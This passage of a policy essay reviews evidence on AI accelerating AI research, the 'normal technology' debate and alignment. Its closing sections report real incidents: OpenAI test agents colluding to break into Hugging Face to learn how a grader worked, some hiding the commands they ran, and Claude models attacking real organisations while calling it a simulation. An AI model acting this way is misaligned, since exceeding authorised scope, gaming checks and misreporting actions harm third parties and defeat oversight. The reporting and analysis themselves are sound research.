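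METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

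The figure of 1.9 is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The index also covers only well-specified tasks.

Some of the most important data points are models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Someone looking only at released models could still reach that conclusion. If he is right, outsiders who track only released models may learn about an acceleration months after it begins.

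The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is the hardest part for outsiders to check. METR, an independent evaluator, had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but the public can't examine most of the reasons for those conclusions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

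Anthropic's commercial interests could have biased this evidence in either direction. It was about to sell shares to the public when METR published, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But it also had a reason to play down the acceleration, because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

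METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that relies on developers to announce when they cross a threshold would have depended here on whether the company with the most to lose calculated a value of 1.97 or 2.

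### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. But finding better algorithms takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a standard formula where the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.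 Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final estimate is that labour would have to increase about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase to living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in each other's way. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to her result.

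That match deserves limited weight. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the formula she assumed, and she says it could be substantially higher or lower. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees gave little evidence about risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and METR's past research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

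Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this increase implies each Anthropic researcher has become more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

None of these figures measures r. In the growth model, r describes what happens when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, but at Anthropic people still direct the work and the stock of chips keeps growing. The pace of progress could double once, as AI takes over the routine half of a researcher's job, and then level off. The case for a high r would be much stronger if the pace kept rising, to perhaps three or four times the old rate next year, without faster growth in computing power. METR saw no obvious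 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

The assessment weakens Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence. When he made it, acceleration caused by AI was a theoretical possibility. There is now a measured speed-up, though its size is disputed and its cause is partly hidden, and it has led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. Anyone who rejects the speed premise has to explain why the speed-up will stop.

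### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do, rather than how fast its developers are improving it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on 20 November with harder and longer tasks. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for the best public models, which means these models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

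A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold a year, the same rate METR's data showed at the start of 2026. This unchanged rate doesn't contradict the acceleration at Anthropic, because the time horizons cover public models from many developers, while the assessment included internal models from one developer. But the horizon chart shows fast, steady growth, so it doesn't prove that progress is speeding up.

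The chart has drawn two useful statistical critiques. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how well human working time predicts difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two, so a model's time horizon can grow quickly across that range without the model improving much. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than getting from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked. By the same logic, today's models are keeping up the pace even though further gains are harder.

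The other critique concerns the human times. METR asks people to attempt the tasks and treats their average successful time as exact, even when few people tried or none succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The trend is therefore a safer basis for policy than the horizon of any one model. For example, a law that applied once a model reached a 40-hour horizon would invite years of argument about whether a given model had reached it.

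### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well the company's AI agents handle tasks delegated by its researchers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running programs. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

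Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of their checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. An average success rate hides this unevenness, which the bottleneck argument predicts. If a research project needs both kinds of work, failures in the inference coding will hold it up even if the agents excel at checking training runs.

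Researchers also decide what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate could have risen because the agents improved or only because researchers learned which tasks agents do well. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

Usage figures are even harder to interpret. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. These figures measure only cost and running time, so an agent that spends all night on a bad idea counts as much as one that makes a discovery. Experiments per researcher have reached a record, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's available computing power had also grown substantially, so nobody can tell how many of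 the extra experiments came from agents.

OpenAI asked 101 researchers how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of its headcount. Taken literally, that means a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, so each remaining person would be about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported a twelvefold gain. OpenAI's question was hypothetical and the companies may differ, but the gap is another reason to distrust estimates that come from asking people.

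OpenAI sells coding agents, so its report on how much they help its own researchers is also advertising. Some of the findings are less flattering, which makes them more credible. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents lacked research judgment and produced "AI slop", and that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier instalment from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), cautions that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably lag behind the company's measurements.

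Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, so a change in how generously it grades could change the share even if its work stayed the same. The supervisor's time can also become a bottleneck.

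### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

In these measurements, AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can score millions of attempts, as in coding and mathematics. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because the choice may take a year to show results, and experts may still disagree about whether it was a good one.

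Checkable tasks are also easier to use in tests, so benchmarks contain many of them. A benchmark index can therefore rise quickly while other abilities lag behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration in several measures but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's November update included some work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, of the normal-technology camp, said he was not surprised.

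Kapoor and colleagues ran their own test of open-ended research, in which frontier agents wrote papers and expert reviewers rejected them. Rejection alone is weak evidence that the agents did poorly, since the leading machine-learning conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. But the result fits METR's. Agents that can do several days of programming still struggle to choose worthwhile research questions and to recognise whether they have answered them.

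Mistakes in mathematics can be found quickly because results can be checked reliably. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can verify. By the next day, someone had found a sign error that undermined one argument and others that relied on it, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, The Rundown AI reports. A mistaken choice of research programme can go unnoticed for years because nothing reveals it as quickly.

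Some AI research is easy to check, such as fixing a broken training run or making a model score better on a fixed test. Other work is not easy to check, such as deciding which capability to pursue or whether a surprising result means anything. People who believe in a fast takeoff and sceptics may both be right about what they see, because they look at different parts of the research. Believers point to the checkable part, which AI is taking over quickly, while sceptics point to the open-ended part, which they expect to hold back the rest.

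How much the open-ended part matters depends partly on computing power. A laboratory whose AI has poor judgment can try thousands of ideas and keep whatever improves a model's score. This replaces judgment with automatic testing, but every test uses computing power. If experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests, a shortage of computing power would soon limit this approach too. But if small experiments predict the results of large ones well, AI might not need much judgment to keep improving itself.

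## Whether powerful AI changes the world as fast as it improves

If AI keeps improving itself, a laboratory could own a system better than any human researcher while hospitals still send faxes. For the harm premise to hold, such a system must also change things outside the laboratory before anyone can correct what goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who started the normal-technology camp, think the case for drastic rules fails at this step.

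### From a new method to a changed society

Their fullest statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present decades of gradual change as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. Their forecast is therefore a limited argument against precautionary rules, whose advocates worry about outcomes far worse than the median.

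The forecast that AI will take decades to change the world is based on four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Diffusion covers the last two stages. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

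Each stage has its own speed limits, which Narayanan lists in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* (the essay has the same title). Researchers cluster around fashionable methods. A model that can do a task may be too unreliable to sell. Users need time to learn, and firms have to reorganise, as factories did to use electricity. Test scores provide little information about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90 per cent of candidates on the bar exam, but practising law involves more than answering exam questions.

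Slow adoption can also hold back invention. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human player within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version was safe enough before they could collect data in harder conditions. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra says that developers must wait for the data and that people's reluctance to be test subjects may add a further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor think most consequential work resembles driving more than chess.

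They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, found the tool accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they are, since doctors were already receiving the alerts.

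Figures on general use are also open to interpretation. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Sarma and colleagues note that weak effects on the whole economy have two possible explanations. AI may be spreading slowly, or it may be at the start of a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while firms reorganise and then rises steeply. Only later productivity figures can show which is right.

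### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are genetically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more power, thanks to better tools and institutions. A brilliant system without access to money, machines or networks would have little power. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that power depends on the environment as well as the system, and "that environment is something that we control".

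This makes safety depend partly on what a system is allowed to do. Operators can give it only the access its job requires, monitor it, install circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits, and have simpler, more trusted AI check its work. None of these measures requires the system to have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want these controls, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

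The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but human history can also support the worry that AI could gain power quickly. People became powerful by using their intelligence to accumulate knowledge and tools over thousands of years. An AI system would start with most of that knowledge already written down and many of the tools already connected to the internet. How much power it could gain would depend on how well people had secured those tools.

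Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They mainly mean nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models in few hands, which would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a handful of systems. In his slides, Narayanan adds that it would make shocks more sudden, presumably because society would have had less practice with smaller ones. But he and Kapoor accept in their essay that encouraging openly available models, which would help if AI is normal, could unleash a superintelligence if it isn't. Their argument gives a reason to fear both mistakes, and judging which is worse requires an estimate of how likely each is.

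### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on a system's power lie outside it. They argued that even recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a system couldn't remove those limits by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

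Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave a newer version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a research organisation in November. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere close to it. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI changes society.

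Kapoor and colleagues criticise some technologists for assuming that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. They say some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities, assume the same. They also criticise defenders of existing institutions for treating the bottlenecks as permanent. For example, when a technologist promises cures for nearly all diseases, a sceptic can answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask whether trials could be made faster.

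The question is a good one, but if governments speed up drug testing and firms reorganise around AI, the bottlenecks will offer less protection. Society will get the benefits sooner and have less time to notice the harms. The new version also relies more on bottlenecks than the original did. In 2025, a reader could expect slow change because the models were less useful than their test scores suggested. A reader who now accepts rapid progress in capability has to rely almost entirely on limits outside the laboratory to slow change.

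### When discovery needs experiments

Some of those limits are physical. A cell culture takes time to grow, however intelligent the researcher is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, models how much intelligence can speed up discovery under that constraint.

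In the model, a researcher picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. Many are duds, and some become testable only after the researcher has confirmed others. Intelligence affects the choice of hypothesis but not the length of a test. With probability s, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction p of the pool is worth testing, the chance that a test is productive is

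s + (1 − s) × p

Luuk gives an ordinary researcher an s of 0.1 and a superintelligence an s of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are good, their chances of picking a good one are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, it is about eight times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine.

Luuk then simulated six scenarios, with a hundred runs for each level of intelligence. The times below are averages, and one unit is the length of one digital test.

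| Scenario | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots: 70 per cent of the knowledge exists, with no added duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen: the same, with three duds added per real hypothesis | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10 per cent of the knowledge exists, with nine duds added per real hypothesis | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with ten compulsory approvals | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
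| Physical: like the digital case, but each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with ten compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The approvals represent safeguards such as a second person's signature or a mandatory waiting period. In the digital case, they make the superintelligence about five times slower but the ordinary researcher only 1.6 times slower. The superintelligence wastes so little time on duds that it spends most of its time waiting for permission. Luuk sees this as a reason to regulate what AI systems may do and which secrets they can reach, rather than how intelligent they are.

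Luuk also poses a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence adds little, as in the first scenario. If they are hard, it adds a lot, but hard problems in the physical world need slow tests, so progress is still slow. Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in nanotechnology, for example, has to explain how the necessary tests could finish so soon. Luuk argues that reasoning alone can't replace these tests, because even good theories need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

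The dilemma applies only where tests are slow. In the second and third scenarios, a large advantage and a short time go together, and Luuk accepts that digital attacks may work this way. Even in the physical case, the calendar time depends on how long each test takes. The superintelligence needs about 980 units there, or roughly ten physical tests, which would take ten months at a month per test but ten days at a day per test. Luuk also reserves "fast" for minutes to a couple of weeks. A breakthrough that took three months would therefore count against a fast takeoff by that definition, although no legislature could write and enforce a law in that time.

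Several of the model's assumptions favour its conclusion. The ninefold cap assumes that an ordinary researcher deliberately picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, a rate nobody has measured. If the rate were about one in a hundred, the cap would be 100-fold and the simulated speed-up in the physical scenario would be 55-fold. The model also fixes the length of each test. Luuk calls this its strongest structural commitment and admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

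Each test in the model also settles only one hypothesis. Luuk replies that richer experiments would help little, because the best possible researcher already wastes almost no tests. But an experiment that confirmed five facts at once would reduce the number of necessary tests as well as wasted ones. Running independent tests in parallel would help too. Luuk's stronger reply is that parallel work can't shorten a chain in which each test needs the result of the last, and that large experiments need money and access that somebody has to grant.

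Luuk's main example, drug development, overstates the delay for an attacker. Making a new molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Much of that time goes into proving that a medicine is safe and effective in people, which an attacker doesn't need to do. The model gives good support to the narrower claim that no amount of thinking will complete a plan in a week if the plan needs a long chain of new discoveries that each take months to test.

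### The reply from the forecasters

In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project disputed six of the original essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project first disputed their claim that AI will spread slowly. It argued that they look at the most careful adopters, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. Days before the reply, the social network X had released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project considers AI laboratories, the government and the military the most important adopters, and Narayanan and Kapoor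 had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that access to AI is not the same as diffusion. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. These numbers are good evidence about ordinary offices and clinics in 2024 and 2025, but they don't cover laboratories, which can use their own newest models at once.

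The AI Futures Project next argued that the real world does not impose strict speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, sometimes with ten or twenty hours of practice, so a system that learned as efficiently would not need two decades. A commenter who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected that evolution may have already given learners most of the necessary skills. Fatal crashes are also so rare that even a system that learned to drive in an afternoon would need to cover a great many miles before anyone could show that it was safe.

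Its third objection was to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. People can argue about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were plainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and AI might exceed people by as obvious a margin. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, since record-holders in every field keep losing their records. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they count tools as part of human ability, so better AI would also make the human teams better. Their prediction allows for AI to match expert teams, but a large and lasting lead for AI would refute it.

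The two camps partly agree about control. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted permissions will be useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a much more capable system. It compares these measures to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies lock their files and also try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The analogy is fair for a system that can plan around the safeguards, though whether it would try to is a question about alignment.

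The last two disputes concern what governments should do under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project replied that officials had good reason to prepare for Covid in early March 2020, before anyone had proved that it would spread everywhere. It also argued for preparing even if the danger is 25 or 50 years away, because it would still fall on people's children.

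On nonproliferation, the AI Futures Project said it did not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. Limits on the leading companies could reduce the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. This is a fair answer to one version of their objection, though governments would still need considerable power to enforce the limits. The project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", since both camps support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

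### Harm without adoption

The hardest question for the normal-technology camp is whether anyone needs to adopt an AI system before it can do harm. A hospital that has never bought an AI product could lose its records to an AI system that broke in over the network. Such an attack depends on the adoption of computers, which is already widespread, rather than on the adoption of AI. During safety tests in 2026, AI agents entered the systems of outside companies that had not agreed to take part.

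Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that somebody still has to run such a system and connect it to a network. That is true, and it gives governments a place to intervene, but it requires counting a test inside a laboratory as "deployment". Deployment in that sense can happen on the first day a model exists, long before the years of gradual adoption that are supposed to give society time to learn.

Their other answer is defence, including defenders' use of AI. They point out that email filters and secure browsers stop more phishing than restrictions on writing emails would. But slow diffusion makes defence harder, because an attacker needs only one capable system, while security updates have to reach every hospital and water company, including those that take years to replace old software. The slow adoption that protects patients from a bad diagnostic tool can therefore leave them more exposed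 to a cyberattack.

### Getting past laboratories and institutions

People who expect a fast takeoff have to explain how a very capable system would get past slow experiments and slow institutions. MIRI argues that better planning and simulation would get it past slow experiments. A system could also pay existing laboratories to do the work, as companies already do, but each test would take as long as before. Slow tests matter less the more a plan relies on existing knowledge. Luuk's own example of a "disaster waiting to happen" is assembling a biological weapon from published literature, where the hard part is telling good recipes from bad.

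The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This explanation needs more detail. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. A cleverer adviser might not help much there, because the obstacle is getting many parties to agree. Luuk adds that persuading one official isn't enough where two people must approve an action separately. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it as a magical solvent for human institutions.

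A more ordinary explanation is that people would remove the obstacles themselves, without any superhuman persuasion. An army that fears falling behind a rival can waive its usual tests, and a government can exempt a favoured industry from its rules. In the summer of 2025, the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than the AI Futures Project had expected in its scenario.

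This possibility reveals a gap in the normal-technology forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction, and *Lab vs. Life* concludes that it depends on people choosing to remain cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety regulation to be one of the limits on how fast AI spreads. If governments repealed it to adopt AI faster, there would be less reason to expect slow change.

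### Which harms wait for diffusion

| Harm | Does it wait for wide adoption? | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses and unfair automated decisions | Yes | How fast firms and agencies buy systems and reorganise |
| Mistakes in medicine or driving | Mostly | Testing, liability and regulation |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Only on individual users | How quickly people sign up |
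| Break-ins and sabotage over networks | No | How quickly defenders find and repair weaknesses |
| Reckless military use | No, one army is enough | Commanders' decisions and rivalry between states |
| Weapons that need new physical science | No | Experiments, materials and access to laboratories |

Chatbots are a difficult case for both camps. People grew attached to AI companions, which no hospital board or regulator had to approve first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these attachments, and the delusions some users developed, surprised most observers, while widely predicted harms such as AI manipulation of elections had not occurred by September 2025. A consumer product can therefore cause harm within months of release, even if the economy takes decades to change.

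A harm can also move from one row to another as AI spreads. Today, an AI system that attacks an electricity grid must find a way in. If grid operators later let AI agents control the switches, a misaligned agent would already have access through valid credentials. Luuk recommends keeping a physical step in these systems, such as a key that a person has to turn, because software can't speed that up.

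## Whether law can rest on the difficulty of alignment

People would worry much less about giving an AI agent control of an electricity grid if developers could make sure it did only what its operator intended. The alignment premise is that developers can't yet do this reliably.

A legislature could treat the difficulty of alignment as the reason for a restriction, such as a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. A court could enforce that limit without deciding whether a model was aligned. The legislature could instead make alignment the legal standard and let a company release a model only after showing that it is aligned. Enforcing that standard would require a definition of alignment and a test for it. Evidence that alignment is hard therefore strengthens the case for a restriction but makes the standard harder to write.

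### The case that alignment is tractable

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup and thinks people should probably speed AI up, is optimistic largely because of how existing models behave. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally came across as ethical. Barnett accepts that the model could have been faking this, or could have understood human morality without caring about it. But he finds a simpler explanation more plausible: models learn good conduct in training and apply it sensibly to new situations, as they do with much else they learn.

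Barnett acknowledges that this doesn't show that people could align a system smarter than they are. He argues that they could do so through a chain of supervision. Judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to tell when a slightly smarter AI behaves badly, and train it to stop. Once they have aligned that system, it can help them supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on.

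OpenAI researchers tried a version of this chain in 2023, using small models to train larger ones through several intermediate sizes. The chain helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to alignment. Barnett could answer that the supervising models were too weak to reason about what people want, and that stronger ones might do better. That is possible, but the chain would still be a research proposal, which a government could not count on.

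Barnett also thinks a failure of alignment would be less dangerous than advocates of strict rules believe. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of trying to overthrow governments. This is an objection to the harm premise, and someone who thinks alignment is very hard could still accept it.

GPT-4 mostly answered questions in short conversations. By 2026, developers were letting models use tools and work alone for hours or days, which is a much harder test of whether good conduct carries over to new situations.

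### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

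OpenAI had given each agent a program to break into and told it to use one particular flaw, warning that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

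Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret answer to any of the tasks. But they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

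The agents' written reasoning is the strongest evidence that this was more than a misunderstanding. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another called the attack "outside intended scope" but went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns sometimes changed what an agent did. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack took part in it, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

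Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The tests were small. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they wrote about fooling the grader, never about fooling people.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and left messages there. OpenAI paused some tests,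 wiped the store and approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the things a legislator would most want to know.

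### Break-ins by Claude and other models

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own tests. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They also had not told it which systems it was allowed to attack.

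In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers around the world use, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that Claude's own account didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

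Anthropic also restarted the models partway through the incidents after editing what they could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but kept attacking in most of the reruns.

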